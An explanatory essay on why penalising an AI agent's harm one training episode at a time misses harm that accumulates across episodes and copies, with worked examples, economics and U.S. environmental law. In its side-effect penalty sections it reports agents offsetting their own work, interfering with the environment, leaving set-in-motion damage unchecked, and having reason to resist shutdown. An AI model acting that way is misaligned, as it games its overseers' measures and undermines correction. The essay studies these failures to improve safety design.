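# Counting an AI agent's harm per episode, and the harm that builds up across many episodes and copies

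## What does it mean to count an AI agent's harm one episode at a time?

An AI agent is a program that takes actions toward a goal with little step-by-step direction from a person. It may book flights, run commands on a server, or call a bank about a bill. Developers train and judge such agents in episodes. An episode is one bounded run, such as a task or a conversation, after which the agent receives a reward and the next run starts. If the agent does damage while pursuing its goal, developers can reduce the reward, and over many episodes the agent learns to do less damage.

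That deduction, the per-episode penalty, covers the harm of a single run. A popular agent runs millions of times, often with many copies, called instances, running at once. Instances of one model share weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, so they all share any wasteful habit. Cumulative harm is the total harm from all episodes and instances, including harm that appears after they end. The people affected care about this total, which can be large even when each episode does little harm.

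### Rewards, resets and penalties

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. At each step the agent is in some state, and its policy gives a probability to every action it could take next. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next fragment of text, and the policy is the model, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025), for instance, an episode is one attempt by a research agent to answer a question. Every reward is zero until the attempt ends, when the agent gets a score for the quality of its answer.

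*Deep SPI* (2025) formally defines an episode as running until the process reaches a special reset state, which carries no reward and from which the process returns to the initial state with probability one. Algorithms often stop adding up reward at that point. Within an episode, timing may make no difference. Algorithms can shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) reports that developers typically set that factor to one for language agents with a reward only at the end, so later rewards keep their full value. A consequence can therefore count in full if it occurs in the last second of an episode, but not at all if it occurs a second later.

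Counting harm one episode at a time causes no problem in a simulator, because the reset restores the world along with the agent. Outside a simulator, an agent may start a new conversation with no memory, but yesterday's messages are still in the inbox. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) similarly note that when agents place phone calls for people, each call is a real and often irreversible event that can't be replayed like a simulator step.

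The idea of charging agents for damage is about a decade old in its present form. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described a robot whose only reward is for moving a box across a room, and which will probably knock over a vase that stands in the way. A designer can penalize breaking the vase. There are too many kinds of vase to list, though, so they discussed a general penalty on changes to the environment, or a limited "budget" of impact. In its simplest form the penalized objective for one episode is

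score = R − λh

where R is the reward for the task, h is the harm measured in that episode, and λ (lambda) is a weight that sets how much task reward a unit of harm cancels. Researchers have filled in h in different ways. It can be a count of forbidden actions, or the distance between the world as it is and some reference state. Work on side effects has also charged agents for making states of the world unreachable, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes in its summary of that research.

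Li and Shi's method is a current example. A rule engine checks every action, and each violation subtracts λ from the agent's reward. They tested it on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands to a computer. Violations were destructive commands, such as dropping a database. A small model trained with the penalty committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for the same model trained on task success alone. Success rates were low and statistically equal, at about 10% and 12%. The penalized model also took roughly three times as many productive actions, so its lower violation count was not due to inaction. When Li and Shi removed the task reward and kept only a penalty, success fell to zero in every training run, because an agent that does nothing is never penalized.

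The unit of that result is violations per episode. A million comparable episodes at 0.66 each would contain about 660,000 destructive commands, and the rate alone does not settle how bad that would be. For n episodes, spread over any number of instances, what people care about looks more like

total = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) − λH

where H is the harm of all n episodes together. Sometimes H is simply the sum of the separate harms, h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ. A robot that breaks one vase in each of a thousand offices has broken a thousand vases, and a thousand per-episode penalties cover them exactly. The sum works there because each breakage happens, and gets measured, within the episode that caused it, and because one broken vase makes the next no worse. Take away either condition and the two sides come apart. Suppose a thousand phone agents each place one permitted call to the same small office on the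 same morning. If the rules look only at what each agent has done itself, every violation count is zero, and nobody else can get through to the office all day.

### The intuitive and the incentivized episode

Where an episode ends depends partly on what developers choose to call an episode. Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* distinguishes two meanings of the word. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that developers have decided to call an episode and reward at its end, such as a game of chess or one conversation between a chatbot and a user. The incentivized episode is the stretch of time whose consequences training actually responds to. Training changes a model through gradients, small adjustments to its weights computed from the reward, so a consequence falls inside the incentivized episode if it can causally affect those adjustments. The incentivized episode can't be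 longer than the whole training process. In Carlsmith's example, training that runs from January 1 to July 1 cannot respond to anything that happens more than six months after an action, and the true span may be far shorter.

Suppose a chatbot's developer collects a rating at the end of each conversation. The chatbot recommends a quick fix for a leaking pipe, which pleases the user but floods the kitchen a month later. If nothing after the rating feeds into training, the flood cannot change the model, and the conversation is the episode in both of Carlsmith's senses. If the developer also adds a reward for every user who renews a subscription after sixty days, training responds to two months of consequences, even if the staff still call each conversation an episode. The flood can then change the model's weights by leading the user not to renew.

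The label "episode" can also be wrong at very small scales, such as when someone applies it to the prediction of a single token (a word or piece of a word). As Carlsmith understands it, the standard language model architecture is set up so that training also rewards computation at one token that helps with later tokens, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the model is under no pressure to prepare for them. Finding the incentivized episode requires examining the training process closely, and preferably running an experiment. In tests on simple learners, some algorithms sacrificed immediate reward for reward in a later episode, and others did not.

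The incentivized episode doesn't determine what goals a model ends up with. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect gold coins within ten minutes. The model could learn the goal of collecting coins over all time, if that goal earns as much reward in the ten minutes. Similarly, an agent might learn from short episodes to give some weight to the state of the world next year. If it doesn't, nothing in the training corrects that. A penalty can directly shape behavior only through harm that someone measures and that affects the gradients within the incentivized episode. Calling a week of work "one episode" has no effect on training unless the reward also changes.

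### Stocks, flows and externalities

Most effects of an agent's work disappear or stop mattering when the episode ends. The effects that matter for cumulative harm change a stock, which is a quantity that persists between episodes and that episodes can raise or lower, such as the water in a well or the unread messages in an inbox. A flow is the amount that enters or leaves a stock in a given period or episode. Per-episode penalties are based on flows, even though the damage usually depends on the stock.

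It also matters who is harmed. The hard cases are those where harm both builds up and is an externality, meaning that it falls on someone other than the party whose action causes it. Amodei and colleagues treated side effects as a stand-in for negative externalities, because there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. An agent whose log files slowly fill its owner's disk causes harm that builds up, but the owner pays for the disk and so has good reason to fix the agent. Noise from a delivery robot at night is an externality, but it doesn't build up, and it stops when the robot does.

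An agent might run a rinsing line at a small factory and discharge a little waste into a lake in each episode. A sensor measures the discharge and the developer deducts points for it, but the deduction is small compared with the value of the clean parts, so the agent scores best by continuing to rinse. Each new episode resets the score to zero but starts with a slightly dirtier lake. If the developer measures harm against the lake's condition at the start of each episode, the baseline (the state that counts as zero harm) includes all the earlier waste. Other instances of the agent run other factories around the shore. Eventually the combined waste kills the fish, and nobody can attribute their deaths to a particular episode.

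The lake is a case of gradual degradation, in which many small changes reduce the quality of something people share. In resource depletion, agents instead use up a stock faster than it refills. Spam is harder to recognize as the same problem because the stock is a backlog of unread material and the scarce resource is human attention. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that anyone could always have submitted hundreds of comments, applications or filings, but that doing so took time, money or labor. AI reduces the effort and expense enough for submissions to overwhelm institutions built for input on a human scale, even when each filing is proper.

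### Accumulation, repeated risk and interaction

Accumulation of this kind is easy to confuse with a small chance of disaster taken many times. In the lake, every episode contributes and no episode is a disaster. With a repeated risk, almost every episode does nothing wrong and leaves nothing behind, and then one of them goes badly. If each episode carries an independent probability p of disaster, the chance of at least one in n episodes is

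1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in a million and n at one million, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. The expected number of disasters is one, but there is about a 37% chance of none, 37% of exactly one, and 26% of two or more. At three million episodes, the chance of at least one passes 95%. Cutting p a hundredfold lowers the chance over a million episodes to about 1%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the same formula with a separate probability for each query, because some prompts are much more likely than others to draw out a harmful answer. They worry that developers test on hundreds or thousands of queries while deployed models handle billions a day. A one-in-a-million failure has only about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of a thousand episodes. Counting by episode is sound in principle here, since a large enough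 penalty on the rare disaster would give the right average, but training almost never samples the disaster.

Treating failures as independent is a strong assumption when the agents are copies of one model. Copies that meet the same unusual input may all fail on it. This doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it clusters them, so there are more quiet periods and worse bad days. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, warns that a model's errors can compound or repeat across conversations. It also asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message, because its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices." On this view, some tasks are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one user in a million could do harm with them. Claude can thus take many episodes into account while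 deciding what to do in one. This approach suits repeated risk better than accumulation, because imagining the other senders of a message doesn't show how much harm has already built up.

A separate kind of harm arises only because agents act on one another or on the same surroundings, however well each behaves alone. Großmann reviews a comparison by Shen and colleagues of single agents with teams of agents, all built from models trained to follow Claude's constitution. The teams met business goals more effectively but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that neither this study nor others like it established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so the groups may have amplified small faults already present in each agent.

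In a simpler case, neither agent is faulty. One controls a building's boiler and turns it up when the rooms are cold. The other controls the windows and opens them when the rooms are stuffy. Each agent alone keeps the building comfortable at little cost and would pass any test a developer ran on it in isolation. Together they can burn fuel all night, because the boiler heats air that the windows let out. This can happen on a single cold night, without any earlier buildup or unlikely event.

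## How can every episode look nearly harmless while the total is severe?

Cumulative harm is harder to notice than the fuel that the boiler and the windows waste in a single night, which would show up on one heating bill. Each episode's own figure can be close to zero and still be correct for what it measures. The total can be higher than those figures suggest for four reasons. Harm may arrive after the episode ends, grow faster than the activity that causes it, or fall below the level at which anyone counts it. Or every run may stay within its limit while nothing limits the number of runs.

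### Delay

The harm of an episode divides into a part that occurs before the episode ends and a part that occurs afterwards:

true harm = h(during) + h(after)

A penalty computed at the end of an episode covers only h(during), the harm that occurs during the episode. It misses h(after), the harm that occurs later. Over N similar episodes across all instances, the uncounted harm is N × h(after).

Suppose a coding agent starts a test server on a university's shared computing cluster, finishes its task in 20 minutes, and never shuts the server down. The cluster's software removes idle servers after 30 days. If the harm is the time other researchers can't use the server's slot, the episode's penalty covers only 20 of 43,200 minutes. Over 500 such episodes, the penalties cover about seven days of occupied slots, while the actual total is 15,000 days.

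### Rising marginal damage

Marginal damage is the extra harm from one more unit, given everything else that is already being done. If it rises with the total, an episode looks cheaper alone than it is in company. Let D(Q) be the damage from a total quantity Q, and let each episode contribute an amount q. Measuring the episodes separately gives

measured harm = D(q₁) + D(q₂) + … + D(q_N)

but the world suffers

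true harm = D(q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N)

Suppose the factories around the lake could run 2,000 rinsing episodes in a season. Each episode is worth 1.5 units of value and discharges one unit of waste. Total damage is 0.001 times the square of the total discharge. The example involves no delay or faulty sensor.

The developer tests the agent in a simulator that resets to a clean lake before each episode. Each episode therefore does 0.001 × 1² = 0.001 of harm, less than a tenth of a percent of the episode's benefit. The agent scores 1.499 for rinsing and nothing for standing idle, so it learns to rinse. Over 2,000 episodes, the measured harm adds up to 2, and the developer expects a net benefit of 2,998. The true damage is 0.001 × 2,000² = 4,000 against benefits of 3,000, a net loss of 1,000 for the season.

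The missing 3,998 comes from squaring a sum. The square of q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N contains each episode's own square and a term 2qᵢqⱼ for every pair of episodes. Each pair of one-unit discharges therefore adds 0.002 to the damage, and 2,000 episodes form 1,999,000 pairs. A test of one episode contains no pairs, so it would still give 0.001 if it were run more carefully or repeated ten thousand times.

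| Episodes | Benefits | Harm measured one episode at a time | True damage | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.499 |
| 500 | 750 | 0.5 | 250 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1,500 | 2,250 | 1.5 | 2,250 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 2 | 4,000 | −1,000 |

The first 500 episodes are well worth running. The last 500 bring in another 750 of benefits and do 1,750 of damage, and the two-thousandth discharge alone adds 3.999. Yet all the episodes are identical, so a monitor that inspects them individually has no grounds for stopping some and allowing others. (What each should be charged is a separate problem.)

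The squared curve is a simplifying assumption, and a real lake's curve would be messier. But the separate figures sum to less than the total for any curve where zero discharge does no damage and each further unit does more harm than the last.

The same can happen with information. Großmann cites work by Glukhov and colleagues in which a language model's answers were individually safe but revealed harmful information when combined. A filter that checks one answer at a time would pass all of them.

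### Tolerance

Developers often ignore harm below some cutoff e. Sensors are noisy, and an agent that pays for every trifle may learn to do nothing. The measured harm of an episode is then

h if h ≥ e, and 0 if h < e

so N episodes can do almost N × e of harm while every record shows zero. Suppose a rule lets an agent leave up to 10 megabytes of temporary files on a disk that several companies share. An agent that leaves 9 megabytes each time never breaks the rule, and after a million episodes it has filled 9 terabytes. In the lake example, a cutoff of 0.01 would reduce the measured harm from 2 to nothing.

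Penalties based on rule violations, such as Li and Shi's, have a built-in cutoff, because an action that nearly breaks a rule receives no penalty.

A cutoff can also change what the agent learns, because harm below e isn't penalized. If doing slightly more harm also earns slightly more task reward, the best-scoring policy stops just short of the cutoff. A developer who sets e at ten times the harm of a typical episode, thinking that the typical episode is what matters, may find that training has raised the harm of a typical episode toward e.

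### The number of runs

The last gap remains even when every measurement is right. If a rule limits each episode to d units of harm, it permits a total of

N × d

and N is usually unknown during training. It depends on how many customers sign up, what the developer charges them, and how many instances they start.

Suppose a shopping agent may load at most 40 pages from any one website per task. In 1,000 test tasks, it would load at most 40,000 pages from a small retailer's site. If customers later run two million tasks a day that involve this retailer, the agent could behave as it did in the test and still load up to 80 million pages a day, and the retailer pays for the bandwidth. Lowering the limit may not reduce the total. If the developer halves the limit, and the agent becomes faster and attracts three times as many tasks, the permitted total rises by half.

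N may also grow without anyone choosing it. An agent able to copy itself could carry a single fault into many more systems, which is one reason Großmann doubts that near-perfect alignment is good enough. Großmann partly accepts the objection that many applications don't need perfect behavior and that approximately good behavior may be enough.

A large total harm can also be justified if the benefit outweighs it. If harm is proportional to page loads, and each task has a positive score after a penalty equal to its full harm, then twice as many tasks bring twice the benefit along with twice the harm. A per-episode limit doesn't ensure that the benefit outweighs the harm, because it permits any number of tasks that each do d units of harm for almost no benefit.

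### When the separate figures give the right total

Per-episode harms add up correctly when damage is linear (each unit does the same harm, whatever the total), when all of it occurs and gets measured within the episode, and when no cutoff removes the small amounts. Then

H = c × (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N)

where c is the harm per unit. The vases in a thousand offices met these conditions. So would a different lake in which every unit of waste does exactly 2 of harm. The 2,000 episodes would again do 4,000 of damage and bring 3,000 of benefits. But now a single test episode would show a harm of 2 against a value of 1.5, for a score of −0.5, and the agent would learn to leave the rinsing line off. The two lakes suffer the same total damage from the same 2,000 discharges. Only in the linear one does a test of one episode reveal it.

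Adding up the harm measured in each episode gives nearly the right total if damage is close to linear over the range in which the agents move the stock. Suppose the original lake, with its squared damage, already holds 10,000 units of waste from other sources, and the agents run 100 episodes. Measured against the lake's actual level, one episode adds 20.001 of harm, so 100 separate measurements sum to 2,000.1. The true addition is 2,010, so the sum is about half a percent too low. The error is small because the agents contribute a small share of the waste and the harm was measured against the real lake rather than a clean one. A baseline that moves between episodes creates other difficulties.

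The separate figures can also be too high. One reason is saturation, where damage levels off:

H = the smaller of cQ and M

with M as the most harm that can be done. If a thousand instances each publish the same person's home address, and one such leak does 50 of harm, the separate figures sum to 50,000. The true harm is not much more than 50, because after the first few leaks there is little privacy left to lose.

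The other reason is recovery. Suppose a pond clears a tenth of its waste each day and one episode a day adds one unit. The stock S then follows

S(tomorrow) = 0.9 × S(today) + 1

and settles at 10 units. After 1,000 days the discharges sum to 1,000, a hundred times what is in the pond. If people care about the state of the pond, the sum exaggerates. If each discharge makes a swimmer ill on the day, it doesn't, since the pond's recovery does nothing for the swimmer. Recovery also protects the pond only at a given pace: with a hundred episodes a day instead of one, the stock settles at 1,000 units.

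Overstating harm is also a problem, because an agent trained on inflated figures will turn down work that does more good than harm. Estimates for a single body of water can err in either direction, since damage may accelerate while the waste builds up and then level off once no fish are left.

### Kahn's small decisions

Economists described this kind of gap long before anyone trained an AI agent. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) describes a passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York, in the 1950s. It ran in all weather but was slow and uncomfortable, so many people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway didn't make enough money and closed in May 1959, to the dismay of its commuters.

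The Cornell economist Alfred Kahn (1966), in *The tyranny of small decisions*, used the railway case to explain how people can bring about a result that none of them wanted. Travelers decided one trip at a time, and the railway decided whether to keep the line based on the sum of those decisions. If a hundred customers each choose x, and the market responds with an outcome X equal to 100x, those customers would not necessarily have voted for X. Kahn concluded that consumers can lose out because each choice they get to make is so narrow.

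A traveler deciding whether to drive on a sunny day could compare the price of gasoline with the train fare. That comparison left out the value of having a train in next January's snowstorm. The loss came later, and one missing fare had almost no effect on whether the line survived, so both delay and rising marginal damage were at work. Ithaca differs from the lake in that the travelers largely harmed themselves and one another. They had every reason to care about the outcome, but there was no single occasion on which they could choose it.

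Kahn claims only that small decisions may add up to an unwanted result. Ithaca is weaker evidence than it first appears. Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, writes that most inhabitants would have preferred to keep the trains. But people can regret losing a service they wouldn't have paid to keep, so a better test would be whether the inhabitants would have paid to cover the trains' losses.

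William Odum, an environmental scientist at the University of Virginia, extended the idea to physical damage. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared. Landowners and officials converted hundreds of small tracts, deciding each case on its own merits, and nobody planned the total loss. The Florida Everglades lost much of their water as people added drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells for Miami one at a time. Lakes became overloaded with nutrients in the same way, as towns added sewage outlets and farms and highways added runoff.

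Odum thought a higher body should decide the large question directly, but doubted that it would. Officials find it easier, technically and politically, to rule on a single tract of land than to set a policy for a coast, and scientists are most comfortable studying pieces of a problem. AI developers face a similar temptation to focus on single episodes, which are much cheaper to run and easier to score than a whole year of deployment.

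### Cumulative effects in American law

American environmental law once required officials to consider the total. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, such as approving a pipeline, before taking them. In 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued rules that extended this study to cumulative impacts. An agency had to consider a project's effects together with those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, because individually minor actions can be significant collectively. Under these rules, an official reviewing one factory on the lake would also have had to count the waste from the others.

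Federal agencies have repealed most of that framework since early 2025. The Council on Environmental Quality had already narrowed the definition in 2020 and then restored it, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. In February 2025 the council revoked all its NEPA rules, and its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the repeal final on January 8, 2026. The following month, the Interior Department rescinded more than 80% of its own NEPA rules, including the requirement to analyze cumulative impacts, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*.

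The Supreme Court also narrowed the duty in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a proposed railway decided on May 29, 2025. *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review* (Waters, 2026) explains that the Court separated the railway's own effects from those of other projects over which the approving agency had no authority, such as the oil wells at one end and the refineries at the other. The agency did not have to analyze those other projects. The Court did not hold that an agency may ignore an effect of the railway itself merely because it occurs later or farther away. The ruling therefore kept delayed harm within the review, but harm from the combination of separate projects could now fall outside it.

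In an order of June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves interstate gas pipelines, cited this decision and stopped doing cumulative analyses. Its chair, Laura Swett, said that NEPA does not require them and that they waste staff's and applicants' time and money, as Anchondo and Farah (2026) report in *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews*.

Congress then changed the statute. The House passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 249 votes to 176 on December 1 (Brown, 2026, *Congress backs divisive reform to foundational environmental laws*), and President Trump signed it two days later (CBS News, *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law and why it's controversial*). As introduced, the bill directed agencies to leave out of their impact statements any effects that are speculative, separated from the project by time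 or place, or related to separate existing or future projects (Waters, 2026, *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review*). Congress amended the bill heavily before passing it. But a group of environmental law scholars wrote on November 13 that the 494-page amendment had left the rollback "essentially intact" (Camacho, Glicksman and colleagues, 2026, *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*), so these exclusions probably survived. If they did, the statute goes further than the Court, because it removes much delayed harm from the review along with the harm of combined projects.

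Environmental law also has a tolerance for small effects. A categorical exclusion exempts a type of action from detailed review because, in the words of the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), it "normally does not significantly affect the quality of the human environment." Johansson (2026) notes in *BAAJA and NEPA* that the version the Senate passed added new exclusions, some for small infrastructure repairs costing less than $10 million. Not every repair below that figure qualifies, and an exclusion is not an approval. Still, the test applies to one repair at a time, and NEPA affects more than 100,000 federal actions a year. A cutoff based on cost may also give sponsors a reason to split one large repair into several small ones.

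Supporters of the new law, including Democratic senator Martin Heinrich, say it will speed up permits for all kinds of energy projects, clean energy among them. Camacho and colleagues reply that its harms would begin immediately, while its climate benefits would be distant and uncertain. Even at its strongest, NEPA only required agencies to study and disclose effects, so an agency could still approve a project after finding severe cumulative damage.

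The narrow review is defensible because an official who approves one pipeline can't forbid the next, and forecasting what other companies will build is slow and invites lawsuits. But leaving the damage from combined projects out of a review doesn't prevent it. If every reviewer in the lake example is allowed to assume that the other factories don't exist, 2,000 competent reviewers will report a total of 2 units of harm. The other 3,998 will go unreported unless some other body has the job of adding up the waste.

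## Do penalties for side effects stop damage from building up?

An official who reviews one factory as if the others didn't exist compares the lake with that factory to the lake without it. Researchers have designed penalties for AI agents that rest on a similar comparison. Amodei and colleagues discussed an impact penalty, which penalizes an agent for changing the world in general. It should cover the harm that a list of forbidden actions, such as Li and Shi's, leaves out. Whether it also covers harm that builds up depends largely on which state of the world the designer compares against.

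### Reward minus deviation from a baseline

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the idea an early formal statement. Their AI maximizes its task goal minus a weighted penalty for the difference between the world with the AI and a world in which nobody ever turned it on. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into two separate design choices, which gives the general form

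score = r − λ × d(s, b)

As before, r is the task reward and λ is the weight. The term d measures how far the current state of the world, s, is from the baseline b. The agent receives this score at every step.

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. It works when nothing else in the world changes. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. The agent's task had nothing to do with the sushi, but eating it would change the world irreversibly. So with most of the penalties they tried, the agent learned to take the dish off the belt, which they call interference.

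*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) found the same problem in a more complex game, where cells live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have, so a small disturbance can spread. Agents earn points for building or removing certain patterns, and the test measures how much they damage patterns that earn no points. In levels where new cells appeared at random, a starting-state penalty encouraged agents to destroy the sources of new cells.

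An inaction baseline avoids interference by comparing the current world with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to touch it. However, this baseline can lead to offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own work. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. Because the vase breaks in the inaction world, an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt.

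The stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it acts, and gains nothing by reversing it later. To catch delayed harm, designers add a forecast of what will happen if the agent does nothing more.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that an agent may fail to prevent damage it has set in motion, even when the penalty includes a forecast of an action's later effects. In the paper's example, an agent opens the front door to go to the store, and wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. From then on, a broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't reduce its penalty, and the agent leaves the door open.

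When the same world carries over from one episode to the next, all three baselines can include earlier damage, as in the lake example. The first two include it if they are reset at the start of each episode, and the stepwise baseline includes it after every action. If one agent breaks a vase, the next agent's baseline then already includes the broken vase, so that agent starts with a penalty of zero.

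### A thousand reports of 0.1%

Suppose an irrigation agent pumps water from an underground tank that holds a million liters and doesn't refill during the season. In each episode it removes 0.1% of the water it finds. The developer compares the tank with its level at the start of that episode, so every report gives a loss of 0.1%. The fraction left after n episodes is

0.999ⁿ

After 1,000 episodes about 37% of the water remains. All 1,000 reports are true.

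Adding up the percentages would not help, because 1,000 losses of 0.1% sum to 100%, and the tank isn't empty. Each loss is 0.1% of the water remaining, so the first episode removes 1,000 liters and the last removes 368. If the developer had recorded liters, the reports would have summed to the correct total of about 632,000. So the developer can still keep a correct total when the baseline moves between episodes, but this requires a fixed unit and someone who adds up the reports.

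Training on separate episodes includes no such addition. If each episode's irrigation earns 5 points and the penalty for a 0.1% loss is 1 point, the agent pumps every time. If the developer raises λ until the penalty is 6 points, the agent never pumps, even from a full tank. No value of λ would make it pump 300 times and then stop, because the penalty is the same in every episode.

Choosing λ is hard even for a single episode. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that as a designer gradually lowers λ, the agent may go straight from doing nothing to behaving unsafely.

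### A baseline fixed before the first episode

The obvious repair is to compare every episode with the full tank.

| Episode | Water left afterward | Loss against the inherited level | Loss against the full tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 60.6% | 0.1% | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.1% | 63.2% |

The last column shows the damage, but it doesn't necessarily change what the agent does. In episode 1,000, the loss against the full tank is 63.19% if the agent does nothing and 63.23% if it pumps. Leaving the pump off avoids only 0.04 percentage points of the penalty, because the rest is for water that was already gone. With the moving baseline, it would avoid 0.1 points. A fixed baseline does give the agent a reason to refill the tank, if it can.

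To make the agent stop in time, the penalty must also rise faster than the loss, which is appropriate when each additional unit of loss does more damage than the last. If the developer squares the loss, pumping in episode 1,000 adds about 465 times as much to the penalty as pumping in episode 1. A suitable λ would then allow pumping in the early episodes and prevent it in the late ones.

The developer can also avoid penalizing each episode for damage done by earlier ones. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes a penalty applied at each step for the change in the world's distance from the baseline. Over a whole run, the sum of these penalties depends only on how far the world is from the baseline at the end. If the baseline stays fixed across episodes and later penalties aren't discounted, the same is true over a season of irrigation. Each episode is penalized for the distance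 it added, and together the penalties account for the total distance.

A fixed baseline also causes problems, which grow with time. Suppose a neighboring farm pumps 200,000 liters from the same tank. If the penalty is measured against the original full tank, the agent is penalized for the neighbor's water use as well as its own, and it could lower its penalty by sabotaging the neighbor's pump. A long-running inaction baseline removes that incentive, but it requires the developer to know how much the neighbor would have pumped if the agent had never been there. That amount could differ from 200,000 liters, because with more water in the tank the neighbor might have planted a thirstier crop.

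That counterfactual (the world as it would have been without the agent) gets harder to compute with every episode. Wainwright and Eckersley could rerun a SafeLife level without the agent, but a single run wasn't a reliable baseline when chance was involved, so they averaged over 1,000 successive states. A real farming district can't be rerun at all. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic environment, where tiny changes grow, almost any ordinary action leads to a world very different from the one where the agent does nothing. The penalty may then be so large that the agent does nothing, or λ so small that the penalty doesn't prevent real harm. They suggested comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, rather than two particular histories, but knew of no working implementation.

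Offsetting also becomes riskier as the baseline gets older. Some offsetting is desirable, such as closing the door on the way to the store or refilling the tank. But after 1,000 episodes of irrigation, an orchard may have replaced dry grass, and an agent penalized for changing the land from its original state has an incentive to let the trees die. Naiff and Goel argue more generally that reversing a change long afterward can do severe harm because people may have made decisions that rely on it.

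Krakovna and colleagues (2020) suggest keeping the older baseline and using the task reward to protect results that people want, for example by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is intact. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to resist being shut down. A large enough reward might also lead it to ignore harm that occurs after the task. They regard offsetting as an unsolved problem.

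### Three ways to measure deviation

The choice of d matters too. An early version measured only how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. If returning was impossible, the penalty was at its maximum, so an agent received the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. With a fixed baseline, no change after the first irreversible one would add to the penalty.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, instead considers every state the world could be in:

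d = average over all states x of max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

R(b, x) and R(s, x) measure how easily the agent could reach x from the baseline and from the current state, respectively. Suppose the tank has 1,001 possible levels, from 0 to 1,000 units, and each episode removes one unit that nothing replaces. Each episode then makes one more level unreachable and adds a penalty of 1/1,001, so the penalties over 1,000 episodes add up to nearly 1. This total correctly counts the lost levels, but the penalty for removing the last unit of water is the same as for the first, though a farmer would value the last far more. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight. If rain eventually refills the tank, the version of the measure that ignores time gives a penalty of zero for draining it, because the agent can still reach every level by waiting.

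Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. At each step the penalty is

λ × average over goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

where Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could go on to earn for goal i, either after action a or after doing nothing for one step. The goals needn't be ones that the designer cares about. The hope is that an agent that preserves its ability to achieve arbitrary goals will also preserve what people value.

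Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested this on four SafeLife tasks, using a single goal that a neural network generated from random exploration. In the task with random new cells, the penalized agent caused 39% of the side effects of an unpenalized agent and earned 111% of its reward. In the other three tasks, it caused about 28%, 63% and 75% as many side effects. When they raised the penalty weight λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

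The penalties do reduce damage within an episode, but SafeLife doesn't carry damage over into the next one. If harm simply adds up across episodes, an agent that does 39% of the original damage per episode will reach the original total after about 2.6 times as many episodes.

The future-task reward in Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper comes closer to addressing a shared world that persists between tasks. The agent earns a bonus for how well it could do an unknown second task from the state the world is in after the first. To avoid rewarding interference, the bonus counts only second tasks that would have been possible if the agent had done nothing. In the hardest of their grid worlds, an agent without the bonus caused three side effects per episode, and one with an approximate version of the bonus caused about one. However, they modeled only two tasks, not a long series.

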